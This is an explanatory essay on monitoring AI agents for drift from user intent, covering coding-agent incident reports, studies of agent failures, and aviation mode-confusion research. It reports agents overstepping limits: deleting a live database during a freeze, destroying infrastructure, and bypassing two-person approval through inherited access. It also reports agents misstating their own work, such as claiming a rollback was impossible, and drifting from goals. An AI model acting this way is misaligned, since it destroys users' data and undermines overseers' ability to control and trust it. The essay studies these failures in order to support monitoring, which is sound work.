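# Monitoring AI Agents for Drift from What Their Users Intend

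## What a mismatch is and what a monitor does

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or sending messages, to achieve a user's goal. A mismatch is a difference between what the agent does and what its user intends or expects. Drift is a mismatch that grows over many steps, sessions or versions of the underlying model. A monitor, which can be a program, a second AI model or a person, compares the agent's behaviour with something that represents the user's wishes and flags any differences. Coding agents offer some of the clearest examples of mismatches because they work on files and databases, where an unwanted action leaves a visible result.

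### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with an agent from Replit, an online programming environment. He was vibe coding, which means describing software in ordinary language and having an agent write it. Lemkin had declared a freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without his permission. During the freeze, the agent deleted the app's live database. SaaStr reported losing 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

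When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted to running unauthorised commands and to "panicking" when database queries came back empty, Fortune (2025) reported. The agent also told him that he could not roll the database back to an earlier version, but the rollback worked when he tried it. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), he resumed work, tried again to freeze the code on July 20, and saw the agent break that freeze in their first exchange of the day.

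The public record of the incident is incomplete. The Stack points out that Lemkin never posted his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and considers "production" a grand word for a project he had quickly put together to try the product. Accounts also differ on the eleven warnings in capital letters, which many retellings mention. SaaStr links them to the freeze, while The Register quotes Lemkin on them just after describing a database of 4,000 invented people that the agent had created. The "panic" is text that a language model generated when asked to explain itself, so it is poor evidence of why the command ran. The deletion is not in doubt, since Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged it and called it unacceptable.

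Lemkin's instruction, what he said, was to change nothing without permission. His intention, what he wanted, was broader and included keeping the live records safe and continuing to discuss the app with the agent while the code stayed unchanged. His expectation, what he believed the agent would do, rested on a mistaken belief about the system. Programmers normally keep a development database of test data separate from the production database that real customers use, so that a mistake in the first cannot damage the second. Lemkin assumed that he had this protection. "We never thought preview and dev databases would be … the same single database", SaaStr wrote afterwards. A Replit spokesperson told The Cyber Express that separating the two had until then "required manual configuration by the developer".

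For a time, he also thought the damage was worse than it was. He believed the agent when it said the data was gone for good, although Replit's quick-start documentation described the rollback feature.

Researchers draw these lines in different places. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, count departures from instructions and from intentions, and set aside deeper things such as preferences and values because chat logs cannot reliably show them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, bring in the user's beliefs. They define a boundary violation as the agent going beyond what the user "understood they had delegated". The choice matters because the three can come apart in ordinary work:

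- A user carelessly names the wrong folder and the agent deletes it. The agent has followed the instruction and defeated the intention.
- An agent fixes a second bug next to the one it was asked to fix. The user is glad of it, but did not see it coming.
- A user who has learnt that an agent pads every report gets exactly what he expects and still does not want it.

### Three ways a gap opens

Sometimes the agent's behaviour shifts while what the user wants stays the same. For example, a shopkeeper might have an agent answer customers' emails. For the first few weeks, its replies quote the returns policy correctly. Later, after many exchanges with customers who argue, or after the agent's supplier swaps in a new model, the replies begin to promise refunds that the policy rules out.

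In other cases the user's wishes change and the agent does not adjust. A woman has an agent book the cheapest flight to her parents' city every month. After a knee operation she would gladly pay more to avoid changing planes, but she has not thought to tell the agent, so it keeps booking flights with two stops. Wang and colleagues describe a similar problem with permissions, which can remain in force after the circumstances in which the user granted them have changed. For example, someone who gave an agent access to her calendar to plan one trip may not want it reading the calendar a year later.

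A mismatch can also exist from the start because the user misunderstood the agent. For example, a man thinks his agent saves emails as drafts for him to check, but it sends them. He doesn't notice for weeks because he asks only for harmless notes. Then he asks for a resignation letter, to see how it would look, and the agent sends it. Errors of this kind include what aviation researchers call mode confusion, an operator's false belief about which mode a machine is in.

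Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes a real case of the third kind. Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run Terraform, a program that can create or destroy whole sets of servers and databases. An interrupted job had left duplicate resources behind. He asked the agent to identify them, then uploaded a file describing his existing infrastructure, assuming that the agent would finish with the duplicates before acting on the file. Instead, the agent acted on the file at once and issued a "destroy" command that wiped two websites, a database holding two and a half years of records, and the snapshots he had counted on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped him restore the data in about a day. Grigorev was wrong about the order in which the agent would do things, but his goal had not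 changed, and the report gives no sign that the agent had.

The Replit deletion belongs in the same class because of the shared database, and the freeze probably does too. SaaStr concluded that Replit's design made a true freeze impossible to enforce, and Wang and colleagues explain that a typed freeze is weak because a prohibition in a prompt is "a request the agent weighs against others". Lemkin thought his would block changes. The agent's behaviour may also have worsened over more than 100 hours of work, since his early posts were enthusiastic and the complaints came later, but outsiders cannot tell without the full log.

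Wang and colleagues put departures from the agent's intended role and departures from what the user currently wants into a single category, accumulated behavioural drift. That suits a catalogue of incidents, but anyone building a monitor has to distinguish between them. A program that compares this month's behaviour with last month's could catch the shopkeeper's problem. It would miss the problems with the flights and the emails, because the agent has handled both the same way from the start. To catch the flight problem, a monitor needs up-to-date information about what the user wants. For the emails, it needs information about what the user believes, which people seldom write down.

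### What an agent leaves to observe

Most current agents consist of a language model running in a loop. The model receives the user's request and produces either a reply or a tool call, which is a command to software outside the model, such as to read a file, run a query or send a message. Ordinary software executes the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces its next step. The full sequence of steps in one session is called the trajectory.

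A model may also write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers or acts. This can reveal a plan before the model acts on it, but the supplier may hide it, leaving a monitor with only the actions and perhaps the user's messages. A monitor can also use the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes each piece of text. This requires access to those numbers and a method for turning them into a judgement about behaviour.

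### The four parts of a monitor

Replit's main fix after the incident was a barrier rather than a monitor. The company began separating the development and production databases automatically, and according to its current documentation, agent sessions connect to the development database while the published app uses the production one. This kind of barrier works without any theory of what the user wants, but it also stops the agent when the user does want the live data changed. Separating the databases also didn't resolve the problem of the freeze, which covered code as well as data. Replit promised a planning-only mode, in which the agent can talk but not edit, but SaaStr doubted that even this would truly enforce a freeze. Monitors are meant for the cases that barriers don't handle, where whether the user wants an action depends on when the agent takes it.

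Every monitor needs a reference that stands for the user's intention. This can be the user's messages, a plan that the user and the agent agreed on, or a record of past behaviour. If the reference is wrong, the monitor checks for the wrong thing. If it relies on an outdated instruction, it passes actions that the user no longer wants and flags the ones she now does. If it relies on past behaviour, it treats an early bad habit as the norm. More subtly, a monitor can apply its own standards instead of the user's. Tang and colleagues encountered this problem when they used a language model to search session logs for misalignment. The model flagged agents for departing from its own standards of good conduct where the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction.

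The second part is what the monitor can observe. In the Replit case, a monitor that saw only the command to wipe the development database might have taken it for drastic but routine housekeeping. The command was dangerous because this database was also the live one. Missing context can produce false accusations too. Tang and colleagues found that their model blamed agents for failures based on project files and tool calls that were absent from the log. A monitor that relies on the agent's own reports will be misled by any errors in them, as Lemkin was when he read that the rollback was impossible.

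A monitor also needs a rule that compares the two. The rule may be as plain as "while the freeze is on, stop every command that writes to a file or database". It may also be a second language model that reads the request and the proposed action and gives a score, with a flag for any score above a threshold. Plain rules are predictable but literal, so a list of forbidden commands misses a harmless-sounding command with the same effect. A model can take meaning into account but is less predictable, and someone still has to choose the threshold. Either kind can reach the wrong verdict even with a sound reference and a full view.

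In the last step, the monitor flags the mismatch and responds to it. It may write a line in a log, notify the user, hold the action until the user approves it, or shut the agent down. Even a correct verdict can fail to prevent harm if the response is too slow or doesn't stop the agent. In one incident that Wang and colleagues describe, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds, so a notification would have reached a person too late. In another, a user saw an agent deleting her emails in bulk and sent repeated stop commands from her phone, but the deletions continued until she reached her computer and ended the program there. The response therefore has to depend on how easily the action can be undone. A log entry may be enough for an edit that takes one click to undo, but a deletion that might be permanent has to be checked before the command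 runs.

As far as the evidence shows, the only monitor in Lemkin's case was Lemkin himself. He had a clear reference, his own freeze order. He could see the chat and the app but apparently not each command as it ran, and the records were already gone by the time he confronted the agent.

### Counting a monitor's errors

A monitor can make two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable actions that it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of unacceptable actions that it lets through. In an invented example, an agent performs 1,000 actions, of which the user would reject 10.

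| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted actions | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Acceptable actions | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| All actions | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

The false negative rate is 2 out of 10, or 20%. The false positive rate is 99 out of 990, or 10%. Neither number tells the user what she most wants to know when a warning appears, which is how likely it is to be right. Of the 107 flags only 8 are correct, about 7.5%. The cause is the rarity of unwanted actions. If *u* is the share of actions that are unwanted, then

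share of flags that are correct = (1 − FNR) × *u* ÷ [(1 − FNR) × *u* + FPR × (1 − *u*)]

where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. Keep the same monitor and let the agent improve until only 1 action in 1,000 is unwanted, and the share of correct flags falls to about 0.8%. The better the agent, the more of the warnings are false alarms.

Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but lets more unwanted actions through. Suppose the monitor now flags only 11 of the 990 acceptable actions, but also only 5 of the 10 unwanted ones. The false positive rate drops to about 1.1% and nearly a third of the flags are correct, but half of the unwanted actions get through. Whether the higher threshold is better depends on what those five missed actions are. Overall accuracy doesn't help with this decision, because a monitor that never flags anything still classifies 990 of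 the 1,000 actions correctly.

A false positive rate can be measured per action or per session, and the two can differ widely. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of acceptable actions and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a session of 50 acceptable actions is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or roughly 39%. At 10% per action, it is above 99%.

Both rates also depend on who decided that an action was unacceptable, and by what standard. The agent that deleted the carelessly named folder followed the user's instruction but seriously violated the user's intention, so a monitor that let the deletion through would be correct if judged by the instruction and would have missed an error if judged by the intention.

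## How mismatch shows up in real use

When a user tells an agent that it has done the wrong thing, which researchers call pushback, the complaint is evidence of a mismatch by the user's own standard. Much of the evidence on mismatches in everyday work comes from pushback in coding sessions, because some developers publish their session logs with their code. Other evidence comes from press reports of incidents, which cover fewer cases but more serious damage.

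### From complaints to episodes

Tang and colleagues collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. Developers used an agent inside a code editor in 12,231 sessions and at the command line, where they tend to hand over larger tasks, in the other 8,343. The researchers had a language model, GPT-5.4, read each session as a whole, because a complaint in the eighth turn may make sense only alongside an instruction in the third. They instructed it to count a breakdown only if the developer had visibly corrected the agent or objected. For each breakdown, the model wrote a record, called an episode, with quotations and turn numbers as evidence.

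This first pass produced 29,896 candidate episodes. In a second pass, the same model checked whether the quotations supported each claim and rejected nearly half of the candidates, leaving 16,118. Over a third of the rejected candidates were dropped because the log might have left out some of the agent's actions. The results of the second pass depended heavily on its prompt. When the researchers removed the descriptions of typical errors, the model kept many more candidates, and 27 of the 30 extra ones they checked were false.

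Two experts then read 200 of the surviving episodes and judged 93% of them genuine, with a 95% confidence interval from 89% to 96%. To estimate what the method missed, annotators rated 30 sessions on a scale from 0 to 2, where 2 meant the method had caught every valid episode. The average was 1.77. The labels on the episodes are less reliable. The model's label matched the experts' in 84% of cases for the form of the mismatch, 72% for its cause and 64% for the severity of the damage.

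### Seven forms of mismatch

Tang and colleagues sorted the episodes into seven forms. About 30% of episodes fit more than one form, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Form | What the agent does | All | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | Breaks an explicit rule the developer set | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread intent | Acts on a wrong reading of the request | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
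| Inaccurate self-report | Misstates the status of its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Faulty implementation | Attempts the right task but writes incorrect code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Wrong diagnosis | Misjudges the code or the state of the system | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Overreach | Goes beyond the scope of the request | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Execution error | Issues a malformed command or runs it in the wrong place | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

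Many constraint violations are minor, such as an agent that keeps asking for confirmation after the developer has told it to stop, but others are serious. One developer wanted to let people log in without passwords, and the agent changed the cloud configuration and destroyed the existing user accounts. Its next set of changes would have deleted them again. Tang and colleagues class this as a constraint violation, although in their account the agent should have inferred the constraint once the first loss was discovered. Broken rules and misread intentions are therefore harder to separate than the table suggests.

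When an agent misreads a user's intent, it has usually made a plausible guess. One developer asked whether a page could have pagination, and the agent added infinite scrolling. The developer then asked how to get to the next page. In 44% of the episodes where an agent misread intent, the request had left out something that mattered.

When agents misreport their own work, they typically claim success too early. One developer asked an agent to verify, item by item, that a feature was complete. The agent reported that all ten parts were in place, but the developer's next message was a database error about a missing column.

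Overreach covers much of what other researchers call overeager action, which serves the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one case, a developer asked why one slide was in landscape, and the agent changed the proportions of the slides. The developer wanted an explanation, and wanted the whole presentation to be in landscape.

The study explains causes less fully. The largest category, at 36.49%, is failure to follow a clearly received instruction, which mostly restates the problem. In another 26.85% of episodes, the log did not show a cause. Underspecified requests account for 15.36%, acting before gathering enough information for 11.11%, and widening the task for 9.47%. Only 4.30% were attributed to lost context, where the agent failed to carry forward an earlier rule or decision. This seems to be evidence against the idea that agents break rules mainly because they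 forget them as a session grows, but a forgotten rule and an ignored one can look the same in a log, and cause labels were among the least reliable.

### Damage and repair

In 90.50% of episodes, the only visible harm was the developer's lost time and trust. Another 8.44% involved damage that was easy to reverse. Eleven episodes, or 0.07%, involved damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of these an agent exceeded an explicit limit on its authority. In one, an agent finalised a software release without confirmation. In another, an agent rewrote a project's version history and deleted unsaved work. Five of the 11 episodes affected systems outside the project. Such systems accounted for 7.82% of the damage caused by command-line agents and 1.60% of the damage caused by editor agents, probably because command-line agents deploy software and call outside services more often.

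Only 1,504 episodes, or 9.33%, had a visible resolution, since developers report failures more readily than they confirm fixes. Of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91.49%, the developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%. The last figure is low partly because the method doesn't count mistakes that the agent fixed before the developer commented on them.

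### Changes over time

Mismatches cluster in consecutive sessions within a repository. The probability that a session contained an episode was 0.519 if the previous session had one and 0.336 if it did not. The same forms also tended to recur. Among neighbouring sessions that both had episodes, execution errors followed execution errors about four times as often as chance would predict, and faulty implementations followed each other 1.6 times as often. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that such problems return until someone fixes the source, such as a wrong path. A strict developer or a badly documented project could also produce some of this pattern by raising the number of complaints in every session. The result is a reason to watch the session after a bad one, but it does not establish that the agent's behaviour is drifting.

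Between February 2025 and April 2026, the overall rate of mismatch episodes fell by about 0.008 per user turn each month. Constraint violations and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of episodes, while the share of wrong diagnoses, overreach and faulty implementations shrank.

A growing share of a falling total can still mean fewer cases. If episodes fall from 12 to 6 per 100 turns while the share that are constraint violations rises from 30% to 45%, developers would see 2.7 violations per 100 turns, down from 3.6. The finding is that agents got better at keeping to rules, but more slowly than they got better at writing code.

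The shift towards command-line agents makes both trends harder to interpret. Command-line sessions averaged 0.051 episodes per user turn, against 0.132 in editors, and most of them came late in the period, which alone would lower the overall rate. When the researchers reran the trends in shares separately for the two settings, the share of constraint violations rose significantly in each. The share of inaccurate self-reports also rose in each, but neither rise was statistically significant, so the evidence for that trend is weaker. The logs also can't be used to compare models, because most don't record which model was running.

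One possible explanation, which Tang and colleagues suggest but did not test, is that training rewards what is easy to measure. It is easier to run tests on code than to check whether an agent obeyed a developer's rule or reported honestly.

### How often users object

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) measured friction turn by turn. Its dataset had grown to almost 18,000 sessions by September 2026, and an early release supplied part of Tang and colleagues' sample. Claude Code users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and in 45.7% pushed back after it had finished, so they resisted in some way in about half of all turns. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns.

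These numbers differ from the roughly five episodes per 100 command-line turns in Tang and colleagues' study in large part because the researchers counted different things. Baumann and colleagues included any message that corrected or redirected the agent, even when the user had just changed their mind, for example by deciding to skip the tests. A small language model labeled the messages. Its labels for whether a message was pushback matched the human reference labels in 79% of cases, while two human annotators agreed with each other in 94%. The 45.7% is therefore a rough measure of how much users steer the agent, and some of that steering reflects a change in what the user wants rather than a mistake by the agent.

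Users do not seem to change their goals outright often. The model labelled the user a "mind changer" in 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the code, and in 8.0% of other sessions. More often, users kept the same goal and corrected how the agent pursued it.

Presenting a finished plan and asking to begin accounts for only 0.1% of Claude Code's tool calls, but it was the last step in 14.7% of interrupted turns. Users apparently often discover how the agent has understood their request when they see its plan.

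Rates of interruption and pushback stayed roughly stable from January to September 2026. The falling rate that Tang and colleagues reported comes from an earlier period and a narrower measure, so the two results don't contradict each other, but neither shows whether people object less to the newest agents.

The share of agent-written code that developers keep is another signal, and it can be measured even when they don't complain. Of the lines agents wrote, 59.4% made it into a commit, a saved version of the project. Developers chose to leave out most of the rest. The figure was 44.3% in the April release, but the number of repositories had since grown from 205 to 707 and the mix of agents had changed, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that agents had improved. When the agent wrote nearly all the code, 65.0% of its lines were committed. Baumann and colleagues point out that this could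 mean the code was better or that users checked less of it.

### Mismatches that draw no complaint

User pushback doesn't reveal mismatches that the user never noticed or silently fixed. A developer who sees an agent break a rule is likely to object, but a small bug is often quicker to fix by hand, so the table may overstate the share of constraint violations. Entire sessions can also be missing. The tool behind SWE-chat stores a log only when the developer commits something, so it may not record sessions in which the user gave up.

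Outside coding, most failures seem to be silent. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) examined 100,000 chatbot conversations and found that in 79% of failures the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. When they replaced the original 2024 replies with replies from three recent models, failures became much rarer, but most were still silent. The proportion of silent failures may be lower for coding agents, since broken code often produces an error that the user can't miss.

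Experience changes what users report. In *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), 85.6% of the least fluent users' failures were invisible, compared with 22.1% for highly fluent users. The fluent users had more failures overall because they pushed back more and refined their requests as they went. Developers who install session-logging tools are probably closer to the fluent end. A company that receives fewer complaints could wrongly conclude that its agent is better when its newer customers are just less experienced.

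Some researchers look for mismatches without waiting for users to complain. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research group Transluce ran automated judges over 8,600 coding transcripts, looking among other things for agents that oversold their success. Baumann and colleagues cite its rate for SWE-chat as 1.8% of sessions. Tang and colleagues' totals come to about 18 inaccurate self-reports per 100 sessions. The two figures measure different things, because one session can contain several inaccurate self-reports and Tang and colleagues include honest mistakes that the developer contradicts a moment later. Using either figure as the rate at which agents misreport their work requires specifying how bad a report has to be to count.

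Another approach is to survey users. The questionnaire in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) describes five kinds of failure, each with a short scenario, and asks how often participants have encountered each kind and what happened the last time. This can reveal cases that users handled without comment, but not those they never noticed.

### Evidence from public incidents

Coding logs also leave out most of what people ask other agents to do. *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) draws on 221 Reddit posts and 14 interviews about agents that operate websites. It describes agents that misunderstood instructions, made wrong purchases and misdirected messages. The sample is small and covers an earlier generation of agents, and the posts were chosen because something had gone wrong, so the study cannot provide a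 failure rate.

Wang and colleagues compiled the broadest collection, drawing 695 incidents from two public repositories of AI failures and sorting them into 12 failure modes. They classified an incident as low autonomy if a person was involved in each of the system's contributions, and as high autonomy if the system took the lead. Four of the modes are most directly relevant to monitoring.

Limited visibility, in which users cannot tell what an agent is doing, has done or is about to do, appears in 38 incidents, split evenly between low and high autonomy. One user asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing. The agent removed a folder with about 15 years of family photographs. In another case, an attacker planted instructions in a trading agent's dashboard, and nobody noticed them until about $106,200 in cryptocurrency was gone.

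Undetected failure appears in 152 incidents, 114 of them at low autonomy. In those cases, the error was usually in finished work that looked normal. At high autonomy, the agent or its users could build on the error. An agent from Lovable, a service that builds apps from descriptions, wrote an access check with reversed logic, which blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 apps went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. A monitor that relied on pushback would not have detected the flaw during that time.

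Wang and colleagues coded accumulated behavioural drift in 56 incidents, 43 at low autonomy and 13 at high. In their clearest example involving an agent, one based on Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers repeatedly talked it into cutting prices and giving away stock. It set prices to zero and bought unsuitable items, including a live fish, until the business went broke. A single discount could look like good customer service, and the customer who received it had no reason to complain. It became clear that the agent had drifted from its goal of making a profit only when someone added up the results.

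Drift was also the mode the two coders agreed on least when they labelled incidents independently. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is still respectable, but the coders had source reports written after the fact, whereas a monitor has to make the same judgement while the behaviour is still changing.

Overextended authority, where a permission granted for one purpose carries over into others, accounts for 44 incidents, 28 of them at high autonomy. According to Wang and colleagues, Amazon assigned its Kiro coding agent to fix a bug in December 2025, and the agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. The agent decided to delete and recreate the environment, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. It would have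 passed a check for the necessary permission, but that access belonged to the engineer's role, and the engineer had not made the decision to delete the environment.

These counts are not rates, because the repositories do not record how many times agents did similar work without trouble. Journalists also favour stories that are dramatic or involve well-known products. The search missed some cases too. When Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records it had passed over, they found 23 more that qualified. The split by autonomy cannot show that autonomy causes a given failure, since the high-autonomy cases come mostly from recent years, when the systems were also more capable. The incidents do add evidence of severe harm, which is scarce in the coding logs. Tang and colleagues found only 11 cases there of damage that was hard to reverse, too few to support firm conclusions about how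 such damage comes about.

### What a monitor has to catch

A monitor for coding agents would have to start with the rules the user has already stated. It needs to find them anywhere in the session, check each later tool call against them, and drop any rule the user withdraws.

The monitor has to check an agent's claims of success against test results, error messages or the state of the files, and sometimes has to run a test of its own.

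Misread intent is harder to detect because the agent's action often fits the words of the request. For example, an agent asked to divide up a long page might add infinite scrolling, which fits the request even if the user wanted something else. A monitor could help more by flagging the ambiguity while the agent is still planning, when many users step in anyway.

For the vending business, the monitor would need to keep a running total, such as profit or the number of exceptions granted, and compare it with the owner's goal. For the Kiro case, it would need to know who granted a permission and for what task, which a list of what the agent's account can do does not include.

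Monitoring has to work without disrupting users' ordinary work. SWE-chat contains about two million tool calls, or roughly 110 per session. At a false positive rate of 1% per call, a user would see about one false alarm in an average session, while damage that is hard to reverse was found in at most 11 of more than 20,000 sessions. Monitors are also hard to test. If developers treat every action that drew no pushback as acceptable, they will mark the monitor wrong each time it catches something the user missed. They need at least some sessions in which a person has inspected the work itself.

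## Automation surprise and mode confusion in cockpits and cars

Lemkin believed his freeze would block changes, and Grigorev believed his agent would finish with the duplicates before it touched anything else. Aviation researchers have studied false beliefs of this kind since the 1980s, when airlines began flying aircraft whose computers could steer, climb and set engine power for most of a flight. Their work suggests that people will misjudge agents even when the agents work as designed. But it concerns trained professionals and machines with a fixed set of functions, so some of it may not apply to language-model agents.

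### How a machine changes mode

A mode is a state of a machine that determines what it does with a given input. The volume key on a phone changes the ringer in one mode and the music in another.

An airliner has two linked automatic systems. The autopilot turns the aircraft and raises or lowers its nose, while the autothrottle sets engine power by moving the thrust levers. Either system can control the speed. In some modes, the autopilot holds a chosen speed by raising the nose to slow down or lowering it to speed up. In others, the autopilot holds a rate of descent and the autothrottle adds or cuts power to keep the speed constant. A pilot has to know the modes of both systems to know what is stopping the aircraft from getting too slow.

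Modes can change without a pilot's command. An autopilot in a climb switches to level flight when the aircraft reaches the altitude the pilot selected. Moving the thrust levers by hand may change the autothrottle's mode as a side effect. An earlier setting can also alter what a new command does, so that a button that usually starts a descent starts a climb instead.

Mode confusion is a false belief about which mode is active. An automation surprise happens when the operator notices that the system has done something unexpected. Mode confusion can begin long before the surprise, because the operator sees nothing unexpected while the machine behaves as it would in the mode they have in mind.

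### Asiana Airlines flight 214

On July 6, 2013, a Boeing 777 flying from Seoul hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three passengers died and 49 other people were seriously injured. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), describes a crew that misjudged what the autothrottle was doing.

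The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777. The instructor beside him was supervising a trainee for the first time, and a third pilot observed from behind them. The radio signal that normally guides aircraft down the correct slope was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent by eye and from their instruments. At five nautical miles from the runway, they were about 400 feet too high.

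To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change, in which the aircraft heads for whatever altitude the crew has set. William Bramble, one of the investigators, told AeroSafety World, the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, that the pilot had apparently forgotten setting it to 3,000 feet less than a minute earlier. That was the altitude to climb to if they abandoned the landing. The aircraft was at about 1,500 feet, so the automation added power and the aircraft began to climb.

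The pilot noticed and reacted within about three seconds. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. Moving the levers by hand put the autothrottle into hold mode, in which it leaves the levers where they are and doesn't control speed. The cockpit display announced the new mode for ten seconds, but none of the three pilots noticed. Albright, a pilot who writes about accidents, reproduces the official timeline:

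| Time | Event | Autothrottle mode | Speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:26:26 | The autopilot enters flight level change | Thrust | about 170 |
| 11:26:29 | The pilot disconnects the autopilot | Thrust | 169 |
| 11:26:33 | The thrust levers reach idle | Hold | about 165 |
| 11:27:15 | The aircraft passes 500 feet | Hold | 137 |
| 11:27:23 | Speed drops below the reference speed for landing | Hold | 132 |
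| 11:27:31 | The runway lights show the aircraft far too low | Hold | 122 |
| 11:27:39 | A caution alert sounds at 124 feet | Hold | 114 |
| 11:27:43 | The instructor pushes the thrust levers forward | Hold, then thrust | about 110 |

The pilot had selected a target speed of 137 knots. For the first 42 seconds in hold mode, the aircraft was flying faster than that and slowing down, as he wanted. A working autothrottle would probably have kept the power low too, so the speed alone gave little sign that anything was wrong. The active mode and the one he had in mind began to produce different results only at 500 feet, when the aircraft reached the target speed. A working autothrottle would then have added power, but this one did not. Another 28 seconds passed before anyone moved the levers, and by then the aircraft was too low and slow to climb away.

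The crew nearly corrected the error by accident when they switched off the two flight directors, which display steering guidance. If they had switched both off at the same moment, the autothrottle would have returned to speed mode and held 137 knots, but they switched them off one after the other. According to the slides in the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention this reset.

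*Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) reports that the pilot flying told investigators he thought the autothrottle was "always working". He also relied on a feature that activates the autothrottle when the aircraft gets too slow, but that feature did not operate in hold mode. Other Asiana pilots had similar gaps in their knowledge. One ground instructor said he had warned the accident pilot's class about the exception. The airline had neither changed its manuals nor raised the matter with Boeing.

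The NTSB named the crew's handling of the descent and poor monitoring of airspeed among the probable causes. It listed the complexity of the automation, which manuals and training had described inadequately, as a contributing factor. Boeing disputed that last finding, arguing that the system had been used in more than 55 million safe landings across several models, according to Aviation Week's *Asiana Flight 214*. That record shows that the design rarely leads to a crash, but it is weak evidence of how often pilots misunderstand it, since most misunderstandings do no harm.

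The aircraft had a low-speed monitor, but its designers had built it to prevent stalls during high-altitude cruise. On approach, an alert has to come earlier, because the engines take several seconds to build up power and the aircraft has little height to lose. The NTSB proposed an alert whose threshold accounts for speed, altitude and engine response.

### What the early researchers found

Pilots had been describing similar confusion for decades. In a 1989 report for NASA on airliners with computerised cockpits, Earl Wiener wrote that pilots asked what their automation was doing, why it was doing that, and what it would do next. A pilot can read the name of the current mode and still be unable to answer the last two questions.

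"How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?" (Nadine Sarter and David Woods, 1995) is about mode errors, actions that would be right in the mode the operator has in mind but are wrong in the one the machine is in. *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) draws on Sarter and Woods's work to list three conditions that tend to occur together in an automation surprise: the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, the user's mental model of how it works has gaps, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

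All three were present at San Francisco. The autothrottle entered hold mode as a side effect, the pilot did not know what hold mode meant for his speed, and the only direct sign of the change was a display label that appeared while the crew were busy with other tasks. Better feedback might have helped, but the pilot also had to know what "hold" meant. Some researchers describe such gaps with formal models that represent the machine's possible states and the operator's beliefs separately.

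Automation can surprise its operator without malfunctioning. *Automation Surprises*, a 1997 chapter by Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings, describes operators confused by automation that had acted correctly but unexpectedly. Conversely, an operator who has seen a fault many times may not be surprised by it. A count of surprises therefore measures how well people predict a machine rather than how well it works, though the two are related.

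Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, studied reports that pilots filed with the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. In some, the automation raised an alert about an anomaly. In others, it moved the controls unexpectedly, sometimes taking the aircraft off its path, or it disconnected. A pilot can hardly miss a disconnection that comes with a warning, but may notice an unexpected control movement only once the aircraft has begun to deviate.

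### How often pilots are surprised

Accident reports and voluntary incident reports leave out most uneventful flights. In *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots to find out how common surprises are in ordinary flying. They recruited the pilots through the pilots' union, pilots' websites and pre-flight briefings. The questionnaire asked pilots to recall the last time they had wondered aloud what the automation was doing or how it had ended up in its current mode.

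The researchers estimated that each pilot had about three surprises a year. The median respondent flew 28 flights a month, so this is very roughly one surprise per 110 flights. About 90% of the surprises did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one respondent reported damage. The researchers also estimated that a pilot would have a surprise serious enough to report about once every three years.

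One pilot described programming a new approach while already flying one. The aircraft could then turn back towards the start of the approach. He knew why it did this but was still surprised for a fraction of a second. Events like this may make up a large part of the total, so three surprises a year do not necessarily mean three dangerous misunderstandings.

Of the 176 pilots who said how they had discovered the surprise, 89% had noticed it themselves, 7% had been told by an alerting system, 5% by a colleague, and none by air traffic control. The wording of the question makes it doubtful that these figures show operators catching most of their own mistaken beliefs. A pilot who remembers exclaiming "What is it doing now?" has usually noticed something, and the survey could not capture a confusion that nobody noticed or that ended before it had any effect.

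Even if an agent's users report every surprise, their reports will omit false beliefs that have not yet led to a visible result. The pilot who trusted the autothrottle at San Francisco could have flown many approaches with the same false belief without discovering the error.

### Poor monitoring or ordinary sensemaking

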